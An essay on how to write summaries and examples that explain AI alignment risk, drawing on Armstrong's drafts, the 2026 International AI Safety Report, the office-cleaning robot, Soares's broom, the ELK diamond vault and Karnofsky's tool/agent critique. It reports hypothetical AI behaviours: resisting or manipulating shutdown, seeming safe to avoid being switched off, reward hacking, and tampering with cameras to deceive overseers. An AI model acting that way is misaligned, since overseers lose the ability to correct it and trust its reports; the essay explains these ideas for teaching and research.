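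The same reader thought the bullet about power was too mild, because "reasons to suspect" and "could" wouldn't move anyone to act. If MIRI believed that smarter-than-human AI was almost inevitable, it should say so in the first line. Another reader wanted more hedges. Armstrong had put qualifiers at the start and the end, but in the middle he kept writing "the AI would" and "the AI will". This reader preferred "might" or "would probably", which would be more truthful, still support the conclusion, and give people fewer statements to disagree with. Someone else thought nobody would believe that AI is certain to become much smarter than humans, but nobody would care if it only "could some day".

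The advice to hedge more seems better here, because Armstrong only wanted readers to agree that the risk deserves more work, and a real chance of disaster supports that about as well as a certainty does. "Could" is too weak, since almost anything could happen, but "would probably" avoids both halves of the dilemma. The reader who wanted stronger wording still had a point, because if MIRI was nearly certain, a mild summary misreported its position as much as an exaggerated one would have.

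Armstrong overstated AI's progress when he defended the summary. He wrote that AI had broken barriers people thought it never would, "e.g. chess, Jeopardy!, even Go". Other readers pointed out that Go programs still needed a handicap of about four stones against top players.

Another complaint was about anthropomorphism, or treating things as if they were human. To show what an AI could do by copying itself, Armstrong had compared it to a "super-committee" of people like Edison, Plato, Oprah and Goebbels, but a few paragraphs later he told readers that they mustn't anthropomorphise it. A reader who studied rhetoric for work found this inconsistent. When reading the passage on routes to power, the same reader kept picturing humans: a Wall Street banker, a lobbyist, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and an anonymous hacker. Society already deals with such people, so the danger didn't feel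 new. The reader supposed that Armstrong's colleagues had tested their scenarios on the target audience and kept the frightening ones. Armstrong didn't mention any such test in his reply, but said he had made the tone duller than usual because the field already seemed "far out".

Armstrong had included Goebbels to show that an AI could be competent without being nice. After a reader predicted that at least one journalist would accuse him of comparing Goebbels to Buddha, he replaced Goebbels, Oprah and Bach with Napoleon and Spielberg. He didn't act on an objection to his opening line, which says that the risks "in no way resemble" the popular image of the Terminator. A reader pointed out that the robot may not be very clever, but Skynet, the AI behind it in the films, is clever, and its story is close to the one MIRI tells.

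The reader who wanted a pitch also advised showing the summary to a sympathetic but critical outsider. Armstrong asked whether the reader knew one, since "we seem to have browbeaten most of the locals to our point of view". The only suggestion was to email a technology journalist.

### The revised draft and the published article

Armstrong's second attempt, *AI risk, new executive summary*, has six bullets instead of seven but still comes to 86 words. He dropped the bullet that tied risk to intelligence and merged two others. He took his new opening, that "by all indications" an AI could someday exceed human intelligence, from the reader who wanted a pitch. He left out that reader's next line, that history had proven that nobody can expect to control someone much smarter. Another reader had objected to it that Soviet leaders had little trouble controlling world-class physicists.

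The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, then published *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* (Armstrong, 2014), a version without bullet points.

| Subject | First draft | Revised draft | The Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, in the text | "Most goals are dangerous" in a powerful AI | "Most goals become dangerous" | "Most possible goals become dangerous" when the AI is "too powerful" |
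| An AI whose goals don't fully fit human flourishing | "Will enact a pathological solution" | "Could enact a pathological solution" | Sentence dropped |
| Seeming safe | "Will be motivated" (bullet) | "Would be motivated" (bullet) | "Would in fact be motivated" to hide its tendencies |
| Final statement of uncertainty | The probabilities of "either" are high enough | The probabilities of "both" are high enough | The probabilities of "both" are high enough |

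"Become dangerous" is better than "are dangerous" if an editor shortens the sentence, though the two mean nearly the same in the complete version. "Most goals are dangerous" reads as a complete claim, and it is false, because plenty of spam filters do no harm. "Most goals become dangerous" leads readers to ask when. It also better fits Armstrong's argument that an ordinary goal is safe in a weak system and unsafe in a powerful one.

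The word "most" in the published sentence is harder to defend. One reader thought it overstated the danger from responsibly developed AIs. "Most possible goals" is clearer because it includes every goal an AI could have, not only those developers would choose. But it is less alarming, since developers don't choose goals at random. The phrase "too powerful" also makes the sentence nearly true by definition.

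Changing "will enact" to "could enact" matters more. The original wording means that every powerful AI whose goals are slightly off produces a disaster, so a single harmless exception would refute it. Using "could" means only that imperfect goals make a disaster possible, which is much easier to defend. But it doesn't indicate how likely the disaster is, so the summary has to include that elsewhere. Changing "will be motivated" to "would be motivated" leaves Armstrong just as confident about how a dangerous AI would behave, and only stops the sentence from sounding like a prediction that such an AI is coming.

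Changing "either" to "both" corrects the logic, though it looks like a grammar fix. The argument works only if both probabilities are high. If AIs have a 90% chance of becoming very powerful, and a powerful AI has a 1% chance of being dangerous, the risk is 0.9%, even though one of the probabilities is high.

Other changes made the summary bolder. In the first draft there were "reasons to suspect" that an AI "could become extremely smart and powerful", but in the revised bullet it "would likely become extremely intelligent, and thus extremely powerful". "Likely" gives a rough idea of the probability. "Thus" makes power follow automatically from intelligence, which the case of the Soviet physicists calls into question. The longer text instead argues for that step by listing particular routes to power, which a sceptic might think society could block.

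The published article is more cautious in some places and describes AI in more human terms in others. The spam filter now "might decide" to shut down the internet, and a dangerous AI lies "to protect itself" from being turned off. The article keeps both the committee of famous people and the warning against anthropomorphism. Its headline recalls the third Terminator film, *Rise of the Machines*, although its first sentence tells readers to forget the Terminator. But it also keeps Armstrong's final statement of uncertainty, and it has no bullet-point summary that leaves that statement out.

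### Paragraphs and one-liners

In 2022 the Center for AI Safety offered $20,000 in prizes for even shorter texts. Entrants wrote paragraphs, or one-liners of 25 words or fewer, to convince policymakers, technology executives or machine-learning researchers that AI safety matters. The organisers expected to combine the best entries into executive summaries later. Armstrong had worked in the opposite order, shortening an argument he had already written out in full.

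One entrant wrote that humans rule the earth because they are smart, that "some day we'll build something smarter than us", and that it had better be on our side. This covers much of the same ground as Armstrong's bullets in under 30 words, but it changes his "could someday" to "we'll" and reduces everything about goals to "on our side". The entrant noticed that people might take "our side" to mean one group of humans against another. Nobody had done so yet, but the entrant hadn't tried it on politicians.

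The same entrant also wrote that most AI research is about machines that do what we say, while alignment research is about machines that do what we want. This definition is accurate enough for a newcomer and contains no forecast that could be wrong. The entrant wasn't sure it worked as an explanation but had found it a good way to start a conversation, which is probably the right use for such a short definition.

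Another entry compared AI to the superhuman intelligences that people already live with. It had two nearly identical versions, one naming corporations and the other governments, so a speaker could presumably pick whichever the audience distrusted more.

On LessWrong, one user called the contest "epistemically absolutely awful" because it paid for one-liners on only one side of the debate, optimised to convince rather than to be true. The user agreed that it might still be worth running, but thought a community devoted to honest inquiry should attach a mild stigma to such contests so that people don't run them lightly. The site's moderators then took the announcement off the front page, which they normally reserve for posts that try to explain rather than persuade.

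Defenders replied that refusing to persuade people is irrational if the world is in danger and political persuasion could help save it. One of them said that most movements have slogan writers, but conceded that they don't usually work in the open. A critic answered that the same reasoning would excuse anything movements commonly do, including driving out dissenters. The organisers made a narrower case, saying that they wanted arguments that were both sound and effective, would reject misleading ones, and weren't hosting a debate on whether the risk was real.

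One user suggested giving half the money to arguments against AI safety, but somebody objected that this would pay for the other side's propaganda. Another wanted to reward refutations of the entries, and a third proposed testing whether people understood the view afterwards.

The Center for AI Safety's *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials* describes a competition that received over 800 entries, many of them drawn from existing work. After 29 volunteers helped select the best, staff reviewed them, checked the facts, and released about the top tenth. Sharing $20,000 among roughly 80 entries gives an average of $250 each. The organisers had originally promised to test the arguments on each audience as well, but they don't mention such a test in the results. They warn that outreach can backfire, and ask people who want to use the arguments in public to contact them first.

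Fact-checking addresses only part of the complaint. All 80 entries can be accurate and the collection can still mislead, because the judges chose entries that support one conclusion. Paying for refutations would have dealt with this better than paying for opposing slogans, since a refutation identifies the specific qualifier an entry left out. The defenders are right that an organisation may argue for what it believes, but people who borrow a line from such a collection ought to know how the organisers selected it.

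The Center for AI Safety announced the results together with a new bounty for explainers. It offered up to ten prizes of $2,000 for work that people could follow without having read LessWrong or any book or technical paper on AI safety. Entries had to draw on several sources, and the organisers expected most winners to take less than 30 minutes to read or watch. They listed executive summaries first among the kinds of work they wanted and gave Armstrong's as one of three examples, though they did not endorse everything in it.

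One commenter estimated that an excellent piece could take over 100 hours, so even a winner would earn less than $20 an hour. Another asked where the pieces would appear, because a magazine explainer and a think-tank report need different styles. The organisers couldn't promise publication anywhere. A third commenter, who wasn't an expert, offered to interview one and write up the answers, because a beginner can tell what other beginners won't understand.

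### How a summary from 2026 marks uncertainty

Armstrong had to introduce smarter-than-human AI with pocket calculators and chess. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for MIRI in 2025, could open by reporting that the leading AI companies want to build AI that can do anything a human can. Readers can check this fact about the companies. The later steps in the argument still need hedges, and more recent summaries have better ways of adding them.

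The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a three-page executive summary for about 150 pages of text. Governments started the series after a summit in 2023, and over 100 experts contributed to this edition. The executive summary begins by separating risks that have already caused documented harm from those that are "more uncertain but could be severe". It then places each doubt next to the claim it affects:

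- On cyberattacks, whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI "remains uncertain".
- On jobs, "economists disagree", and the summary gives both positions: new jobs may offset the losses, or automation may greatly reduce employment and wages.
- On progress up to 2030, AI could slow down, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically.
- On manipulation, AI-written content can change beliefs as well as human writing does "in experimental settings", while real-world use is "not yet widespread".

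These phrases are more useful than a general disclaimer because they show why a claim is in doubt. Experts may disagree, data may be missing, or a result may come only from a laboratory. A journalist who copies the paragraph on jobs will also copy its mention of the disagreement.

The executive summary does worse on loss of control, the risk closest to alignment. The report's full section covers scenarios in which AI systems escape everyone's control and people can't regain it, or can do so only at extreme cost. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly", with some experts finding such scenarios implausible and others taking even human extinction seriously. The executive summary says that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. It mentions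 neither the disagreement among experts nor extinction.

Each of those statements is defensible, but a reader can't tell from them whether experts consider the danger remote or urgent. One more sentence would have been enough, such as "Experts disagree about how likely this is, and some think it could end in human extinction." That sentence has 16 words, fewer than the executive summary devotes to the economists.

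The word "current" is a qualifier too. The report came out in February 2026 and relies on evidence published before December 2025. At the end of 2026, anyone who quotes its sentence about current systems should include the date, because AI agents have improved a great deal since then.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) puts its main statement about agreement in a disclaimer two pages before the executive summary. The panel's 40 members offer a "broad consensus", and nobody expects each of them to endorse every point. They call their agreement broad "but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". The three-page executive summary doesn't repeat any of this, so if a civil servant forwards only the summary, its recipients won't see the disclaimer.

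### The order of work

Armstrong's drafts and the 2026 report both suggest writing the bullets last, although writers may be tempted to start with them because they are short and everyone will read them.

The writer first lists each claim that the argument would fail without, one per line, drawing on the full argument and not only its conclusions. Next come the qualifiers, which are safest to copy word for word because "may", "likely" and "most" are easy to mix up from memory. The writer then states the status of the whole argument in one sentence. Armstrong's text, for example, was a conjecture supported by comparisons and thought experiments, and no experiment had tested its main steps.

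Only then is it time for the bullets. If there are too many, the writer can merge claims or drop examples, but should keep the qualifiers. For Armstrong's argument, the result might look like this:

- People could one day build an AI more intelligent than themselves, though nobody knows when.
- It would probably become very powerful.
- A goal that is harmless in a weak AI can be disastrous in a powerful one, and safe goals are very hard to program.
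- A dangerous AI would have reason to seem safe while people could still switch it off.
- None of this is certain, but it is likely enough that AI safety needs much more work.

This version has 78 words, eight fewer than either of Armstrong's, and includes the statement of uncertainty that both of his lists lack. However, it says only that a harmless goal "can" become disastrous, where Armstrong said that most goals do, and it leaves out his point that an AI might understand an order and still not follow its spirit. He might reasonably want either point restored. The first four bullets each include a "could", "probably", "can" or "would" because a journalist may quote one of them without the last bullet.

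## Choosing a use case or example

A use case is a concrete situation, real or imagined, that shows what a proposal would do. Armstrong's spam filter example shows in one sentence that an ordinary goal can be disastrous in a powerful system, which several of his bullets only state. People will probably remember the spam filter longer than the bullets, so it matters a lot that such examples are accurate.

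An example's parts should match the parts of the proposal one to one, so that a reader who asks what any part of it stands for can get a definite answer. The example should show why the problem is difficult as well as what a solution would achieve. It shouldn't add anything the proposal doesn't assume, such as a villain or a happy ending, because readers will take the addition for part of the proposal.

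Readers tend to suggest fixes for the problem in an example. If a fix would work in the example but not in the real problem, the example has made the problem look easier than it is.

### A robot that cleans an office

In 2016, most public discussion of AI accidents was about superintelligent systems with badly chosen goals. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thought that these extreme scenarios led to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They were writing for machine-learning researchers and wanted problems that somebody could start experimenting on. Their abstract idea is that a system built for a task can do something harmful that its designer didn't expect. They describe five ways this can happen and illustrate all five with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

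| Problem | What it means | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The goal covers one task and ignores everything else | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| Reward hacking | The system gets a high score without doing what the designer wanted | Disable its own vision, so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the real goal every time costs too much | Throw out a stray phone like a sweet wrapper, because it can't keep asking whose it is |
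| Safe exploration | A system that learns by trial and error may try something disastrous | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The system meets conditions that its training didn't cover | Use its office habits on a factory floor |

The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suits the paper's five problems very well. Each problem is illustrated by a different small accident, so a reader can remember all five by picturing one robot. The example also still works after a reader suggests the most likely fix, which is to take points off for breaking the vase. Amodei and colleagues answer that an office contains many kinds of "vase", including the walls and the electrical sockets, and nobody can list them all.

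A more general fix is to penalise the robot for any change to the room, but then it would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but suddenly stopping may be unsafe if the robot is carrying a heavy box. A reader who follows the robot example for a page or two learns why researchers consider side effects hard to prevent.

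The robot example doesn't convey how powerful an AI could be, because the robot is weaker than the people in the office, who can unplug it and buy another vase. Amodei and colleagues use other examples for larger dangers. One way to limit an AI's influence is to measure how precisely it can control its surroundings and penalise it for having too much control. To show the flaw in this measure, they imagine an agent with one button that cuts off electricity to a million houses. The agent would be rated as having very little control because it can only press the button or not, however many people are affected. They also warn, again without using the robot, that an AI whose reward depends on a human's judgement would have an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

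"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicts that the problems it describes will become more important as AI takes on more important work, but its example of a cleaning robot with a mop doesn't suggest this. Someone who remembers only the robot could conclude that alignment is a matter of product safety. That matters a great deal for an official deciding how seriously to take superintelligence. It hardly matters for researchers looking for an experiment, and the paper even proposes one, in which an agent has to move a block through a room full of vases.

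The example is also easy to retell. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) moves the robot into a household, where it knocks a towel on top of itself to avoid seeing the mess. This version illustrates reward hacking just as well, and the towel probably improves the example. The stray phone would be less convincing in a home because the robot would have only a few people to ask.

### A broom that fills a cauldron

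Nate Soares of MIRI wanted a picture of AI to replace the Terminator. In his Google talk *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), he chose Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and can't make it stop. The example illustrates how a system that searches for the best way to achieve a goal may go to extremes nobody wanted, even when the goal sounds modest.

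In Soares's version, Mickey is the programmer and the broom runs his program. The program gives every outcome a score:

- 1 if the cauldron is full
- 0 if the cauldron is empty

The broom predicts the average score of each action it could take and picks an action with a high one. Because the only possible scores are 1 and 0, the average score equals the probability that the cauldron is full.

Suppose the broom is 99.9% sure that it has finished. Another bucket, in case there is a leak, might raise that to 99.99% and the expected score from 0.999 to 0.9999. The gain is tiny, but Mickey gave no points for stopping and took none off for a flooded workshop, so the broom fetches the bucket. Soares identifies two separate mistakes. Mickey left out most of what he cares about, and he told the broom to make success as likely as possible, which turns a small job into an endless one. The broom follows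 its program exactly and never rebels.

A broom that can predict that being switched off will lower its score has a reason to prevent it, which is a problem for the usual reply that Mickey could just switch it off. Soares then tries adding an off switch to the scoring. Until somebody presses the switch, the broom scores 1 for a full cauldron, as before. After that, it scores 1 for being suspended.

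The broom now has a reason to influence whether the switch is pressed. If it expects to score 0.9 by filling the cauldron and 0.99 by being suspended, it does better by getting Mickey to press the switch, or by stopping him if the scores are reversed.

The next fix is to adjust the scores so that the broom always expects the same score whether Mickey switches it off or leaves it on. The broom then has no reason to interfere with his choice, but also no reason to keep the switch working. It would accept a software update that deleted the switch, or build a helper that ignored it. Soares wanted a system that its operator could switch off, that had no incentive to influence that decision, and that protected the switch from accidental damage. In 2017, he said nobody had found a way to get all three at once.

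Many people think of the off switch within seconds, and the talk's best feature as an explanation is that Soares makes the switch's failure part of the story. But his audience had to follow three versions of a scoring rule, which engineers at Google could presumably do. An explainer who keeps the cartoon and drops the scoring rule describes only a machine that does too much of something, and most people would expect a competent programmer to fix that.

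The broom example has its own faults. In the film, the sorcerer comes back and makes the water disappear, so anyone who knows the ending has seen someone more powerful fix the problem. A broom also obviously has no feelings, which makes the question of whether AIs could be conscious seem silly before anyone asks it. One reader of the talk objected to the assumption that AIs would be mindless machines, because if they could be conscious, a future in which they gradually replaced humans might not be bad. The reply, a reasonable one, was that consciousness is a separate question from intelligence, and that an AI that really shared human values would also look after any conscious machines.

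A bigger fault of the broom example is that Mickey writes the goal himself. Developers train modern AI systems by adjusting them until their behaviour scores well, and they can't look up which goals this has produced. Soares knew that the broom couldn't show this, so he added a second example later in the talk. Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, but it produced humans, who care about love and good food and use birth control. The idea that AI is "grown not crafted" was one of the main topics when he appeared on the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025).

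Soares opened with a different example at Harvard in March 2026, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). In it, mad scientists announce that they have been breeding "incredibly intelligent razor crabs" and plan to put them in charge of factories and weapons. Breeding matches training much better than programming does, because a breeder selects for results without choosing what goes on in the animal's head. But razor crabs are frightening from the start, and an audience picturing dangerous animals is likely to imagine that AIs would develop natural desires like the human hunger for power, which Soares had warned against in 2017.

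### A diamond in a vault

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means getting a model to report what it knows. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of its work on ELK, describes the core difficulty in terms few non-specialists would understand: learning how to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the example of an AI protecting a diamond. The AI operates a vault full of traps and machinery, and the owners watch through a camera but don't understand how to work the controls. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the owners would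 still see a safe diamond.

The AI must have taken the tampering into account, or it couldn't have predicted the video correctly. So the plan is to add a second part, the reporter, which uses the same internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

| In the vault | In the real problem |
|---|---|
| The diamond | Whatever people want an AI to protect or achieve |
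| The camera | Everything that people can observe for themselves |
| The traps and machinery | Actions too complicated for people to follow |
| The predictor | The AI's internal picture of what will happen |
| The reporter | The part that answers people's questions about that picture |
| A fake diamond or a false video | A result that looks good but isn't |

The difficulty is in training the reporter. People can mark its answers only when they are confident of what happened. A reporter that honestly translates what the predictor has worked out, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, will get all of these cases right. But a reporter could instead answer with what a person watching the video would believe. This reporter, the human simulator, gets the same cases right, so training does not favor the honest one. If the markers make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher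 because it makes the same mistake.

The vault example shows this difficulty precisely, but it also looks like a problem about guarding a diamond, which many people have ideas about how to do. Christiano and colleagues call the scenario a "simplified caricature" and explain early on why they don't want to rely on more cameras. Extra cameras might stop working against a sufficiently sophisticated system, and if people have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI, something has already gone wrong.

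The Alignment Research Center then ran a contest in early 2022. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any training strategy that could handle all the known counterexamples, and up to $50,000 for one that was new and promising or that took a new idea to defeat. According to the center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people submitted 30 proposals in the first round, and the center awarded $70,000.

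The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. About 28% of the proposals earned money, and none won the maximum prize on offer. Most of the proposals explored approaches that the center had already considered.

That result was probably disappointing for the research but good for the example, because somebody who independently arrives at an idea the researchers have already tried has understood what they are working on. One prize winner had been on LessWrong for only about a month. The count doesn't include anyone who read about the diamond, misunderstood the problem and never sent anything in.

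In a comment on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one reader reported that the robber in the story had confused a whole discussion group. The group took the robber for an outside enemy trying to beat the vault, when the real worry is that the AI itself might fool people. They wondered whether the robber and the AI were working together.

Other readers suggested sensible ways to protect the diamond, but these wouldn't make an AI report what it knows. One wanted to attach a chip to the diamond that would keep sending cryptographically signed messages. Another proposed a glass box, two metres by two, with sensors inside. A third wanted to train the AI to check how the diamond reflected light.

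The Alignment Research Center had to issue several clarifications. The contest rules warned that better data alone was unlikely to solve the problem, and that entrants would probably need to use the model's internal structure as well as its answers. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* responded to the hope that other sensors or experiments could reveal tampering by describing situations where they would not. The discussion at *Prizes for ELK proposals* clarified that the AI could translate its knowledge into human terms without much trouble, and that the worry was that training might not reward it for doing so.

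The center also required a strategy that works in the worst case, but nothing in the vault example suggests this rule. One entrant proposed training the reporter against a series of increasingly capable judges and punishing it severely whenever it deceived one. The reply was that the reporter might skip ahead and learn to imitate the best judge. The entrant objected that the reporter had never seen that judge's marks, but was told that in a worst-case game one can assume it has the ability anyway, unless the entrant can show why it wouldn't. The entrant accepted that the center could set the rules of its own game.

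A pseudonymous outsider with technical experience in another field describes a similar difficulty in *Can you be Not Even Wrong in AI Alignment?* After enough examples, the outsider could no longer tell what counted as a constraint, was inclined to give up, and continued only by inventing a smaller version of the problem.

People who retold the story had to decide what to do about the robber. A short version for newcomers, *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, calls the situation "contrived" and says that "the robber (or the AI)" might tamper with the cameras. This is correct, but it puts the most important part of the problem, that the AI itself might do the tampering, in brackets. *Croesus, Cerberus, and the magpies* moves the story to a remote island where a king hides his gold. Human thieves can't reach it, but magpies can, so the threat still comes from outside.

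In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander has a thief tape a photo of the diamond over the camera lens. He tells readers not to think of this as the thief fooling the AI. The AI might be able to stop the thief easily, but it gets a good rating whenever people see a diamond, so helping with the photo works just as well for it. Alexander also calls the vault a metaphor and, in one sentence, asks readers to assume that they can never be sure their information is reliable, which rules out the glass box and the signed chip.

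He opens with a simpler example. A language model asked what happens when you break a mirror may answer that you get seven years of bad luck, although it will call this a superstition if you ask about it directly. It has learned to continue text the way people do, not to tell the truth. The example needs no thief or camera, and anyone who has used a chatbot can picture it. Nothing terrible happens in it, so it doesn't show why the problem matters, but it is probably the better place to start.

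The diamond example also makes honesty look sufficient for safety. *Is ELK enough?* describes plans where a direct translator might still answer "Yes" no matter where the diamond is, even though the plan contains all the information needed to find it. An explainer who presents ELK as the way to make AI safe is claiming more than the example supports.

The robber, at least, is easy to remove from the example. Suppose nobody wants to steal the diamond, but the AI breaks it by accident while testing the machinery, and the AI gets the same rating for a picture of an intact diamond as for a real one. The camera, the false video and the two kinds of reporter all work as before, but now only the AI could deceive the owners.

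### A rocket aimed at the Moon

MIRI used to have to explain why it did mathematics that seemed unrelated to real AI. Yudkowsky's answer was *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world where people have aircraft and are thinking about rockets, but haven't discovered Newton's physics. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares MIRI's initials. Alfonso asks why her colleagues study an imaginary cannonball fired so fast that it circles a perfectly round Earth with no air.

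Alfonso points out that the Earth isn't perfectly round and nobody plans to travel by cannon. Beth agrees, but she isn't proposing the cannonball as a design. She argues that if nobody can say how to aim it even in this simple case, people don't yet understand how things move in space, and pointing a rocket at the Moon and launching it won't get it there.

The cannonball stands for MIRI's work on idealised reasoning systems, which often had unlimited computing power. Newton's physics stands for the theory of alignment that nobody had found, and the Moon stands for a good outcome. Alfonso has heard rumours of evil spirits taking over the rockets, and Beth has to explain that this isn't what worries her, much as MIRI had to answer comparisons to The Terminator. Beth keeps saying that she doesn't have a plan, so the dialogue shows more clearly than most summaries do that the work was preliminary.

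The dialogue's weakness is that every reader knows Beth is right, because Newton's physics exists and people have landed on the Moon. This makes it easy to see why sensible people might study an unrealistic problem, but it gives no reason to think that MIRI had picked the right one. Plenty of elegant mathematics turns out to be useless for its intended purpose, and the dialogue doesn't show a Beth who spends ten years on cannonballs and gets nowhere. Such a failure was always possible, which makes it easier to understand Soares's 2020 statement that MIRI's research push had "largely failed".

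A rocket is also too passive an example, because it doesn't look for gaps in its instructions. Everybody can see where the Moon is, whereas deciding what an AI should aim at is a large part of alignment. A year earlier, the Soares talk had used rockets to illustrate a different point, that some systems are under so much stress that small faults destroy them, which is why a rocket is far more likely to explode than an aeroplane is to crash. Someone who has come across both the talk and the dialogue could easily think the dialogue is about explosions.

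### An electricity grid with a guarantee

David Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI, a programme that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024 with £59 million. ARIA funds ambitious research for the British government. The programme's abstract idea is that an AI system should come with a quantified guarantee, such as a proof that the chance of a particular kind of harm stays below a stated limit.

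The guarantee has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of whatever the AI will act on. The safety specification states what must not happen. The verifier is a program that checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is correct.

ARIA wanted to try this in areas such as energy, telecommunications and healthcare. The electricity grid is a good example because engineers already have good equations for how power flows through it, and these can serve as the world model. The specification can require the frequency to stay close to 50 hertz. The AI decides how much each power station should produce, and the verifier checks the proof before the AI is allowed to control a real grid. Unlike the tasks in the robot, broom and diamond examples, somebody would pay for this work, and its success could be measured in money saved and blackouts avoided.

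The power grid is a good match for the proposal because engineers already have equations for it, which are what the proposal most needs. A general-purpose AI deals with people, companies and governments, and nobody has equations for those. Harm to a society is also much harder to define than "close to 50 hertz". A critic can fairly say that success on the grid would show that guarantees work where what was hardest to get was already available, but would be little evidence about general-purpose systems.

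Under the programme's design, people would keep a powerful AI contained and have it help write the world model, the controller and the proof. They would then check the proof with a much simpler program and release only the controller. The programme doesn't try to prove a general-purpose AI safe. If this approach works for a grid, it could work for other jobs, and in each one people could benefit from a powerful AI without having to trust it.

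This answers the objection only if people are willing to limit their most powerful systems to jobs they can specify precisely. Most people who use AI today want to talk to it or give it open-ended work, and a company that released only verified controllers would give up a large market. An explainer can use the grid example honestly by saying that the guarantee covers only the controller, and only as far as the world model is accurate. The sentence "Britain is developing AI with mathematical guarantees of safety" leaves out both limits.

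### Easy to picture, or still difficult

An example with familiar objects is easy to picture, but people already know how to deal with those objects. They move vases out of the way, put better locks on vaults and switch off machines that misbehave, so the example suggests fixes that won't work on the real problem. An unfamiliar example avoids this but needs almost as much explanation as the proposal. The vault example has both problems, since a child can follow the part about the diamond, while the worst-case rule confused people who had read the technical report.

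Choosing a better object probably won't remove this trade-off. Including the obvious fix in the example and showing how it fails helps more, as Soares did with the off switch. For the vault, this takes about 20 words: "You could add a second camera, but the AI gets its reward if both cameras show a diamond, real or not."

When there is no room even for that, the writer has to decide which loss is worse. The cleaning robot is fine for a reader who only needs to know what kind of thing can go wrong. But it misleads someone deciding whether the problem is hard enough to need years of work or a new law, and for that reader the vault is a better choice, even if it is slightly confusing.

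## Explaining alignment research to donors

A donor deciding whether to fund work on a problem like the diamond in the vault needs to know how the work is supposed to achieve its intended result, what would show that it had failed, and how someone outside the field could tell good work from bad. Summaries of alignment research often leave this out, partly because the honest answers are awkward.

In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), said he wanted the institute to develop tools such as hidden tripwires that would shut an AI down if it misbehaved. But he admitted that their value was hard to assess because nobody knew how soon anyone might need them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran GiveWell, replied that this was exactly his issue.

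### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, and a year later Karnofsky explained why he wouldn't recommend it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He writes that he had long kept quiet because he suspected that his objections came from ignorance. He changed his mind after reading a very large share of the institute's publications and talking to many of its supporters without finding a clear response to his objections.

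Karnofsky's first objection was that even an AI designed to have safe goals would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the institute wrote a formal argument that the goals were safe and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked it. His reason was that nobody could test the theory before the world's safety depended on it.

He also thought the institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump from specialised AIs to one better than humans at everything. Without that jump, ordinary AI might change the world so much before such an AI arrived that any theory from 2012 would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet.

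The objection that people remember best is about "tools" and "agents". Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. In his account, both kinds of system calculate which action would do best on some measure, and they differ in what happens next:

- A tool displays the action, its likely consequences and some alternatives.
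- An agent carries out the action.

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, because programmers can usually write the calculation without writing the part that acts on the result. He saw no reason for a tool to trick its user, and thought a very capable one could help people work out how to build a safe agent. It bothered him that the institute had published almost nothing on the idea.

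Karnofsky also criticized the institute as a place to donate. He found no clear measure by which it had agreed to be judged, apart from basic goals such as a new website and vague ones such as more papers. In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from it, 22% of that year's budget. Some supporters said that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, given the stakes. Karnofsky and the institute's own leading figures rejected this argument. On paper, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving eight billion people is worth eight lives, and a donor who reasons this way can justify giving without asking whether the charity is any good.

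### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of the post. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He put the objection about tools in the second group. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour. Yudkowsky then wrote a long reply about tools, and Muehlhauser answered the rest.

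Yudkowsky argued that "show the user a plan" sounds safe only because it is in English. A programmer has to turn it into something a machine can calculate, such as how accurate the user's beliefs are after reading the report. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and dies by suicide, which makes the report accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

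He also doubted that users could check a tool's advice. If someone asks why the chess computer Deep Blue chose a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. He didn't think the institute had neglected an obvious solution, since many well-known AI researchers had proposed solutions and none had chosen this one.

Muehlhauser added that agents are powerful, so people have a strong incentive to build them. Even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might build an agent.

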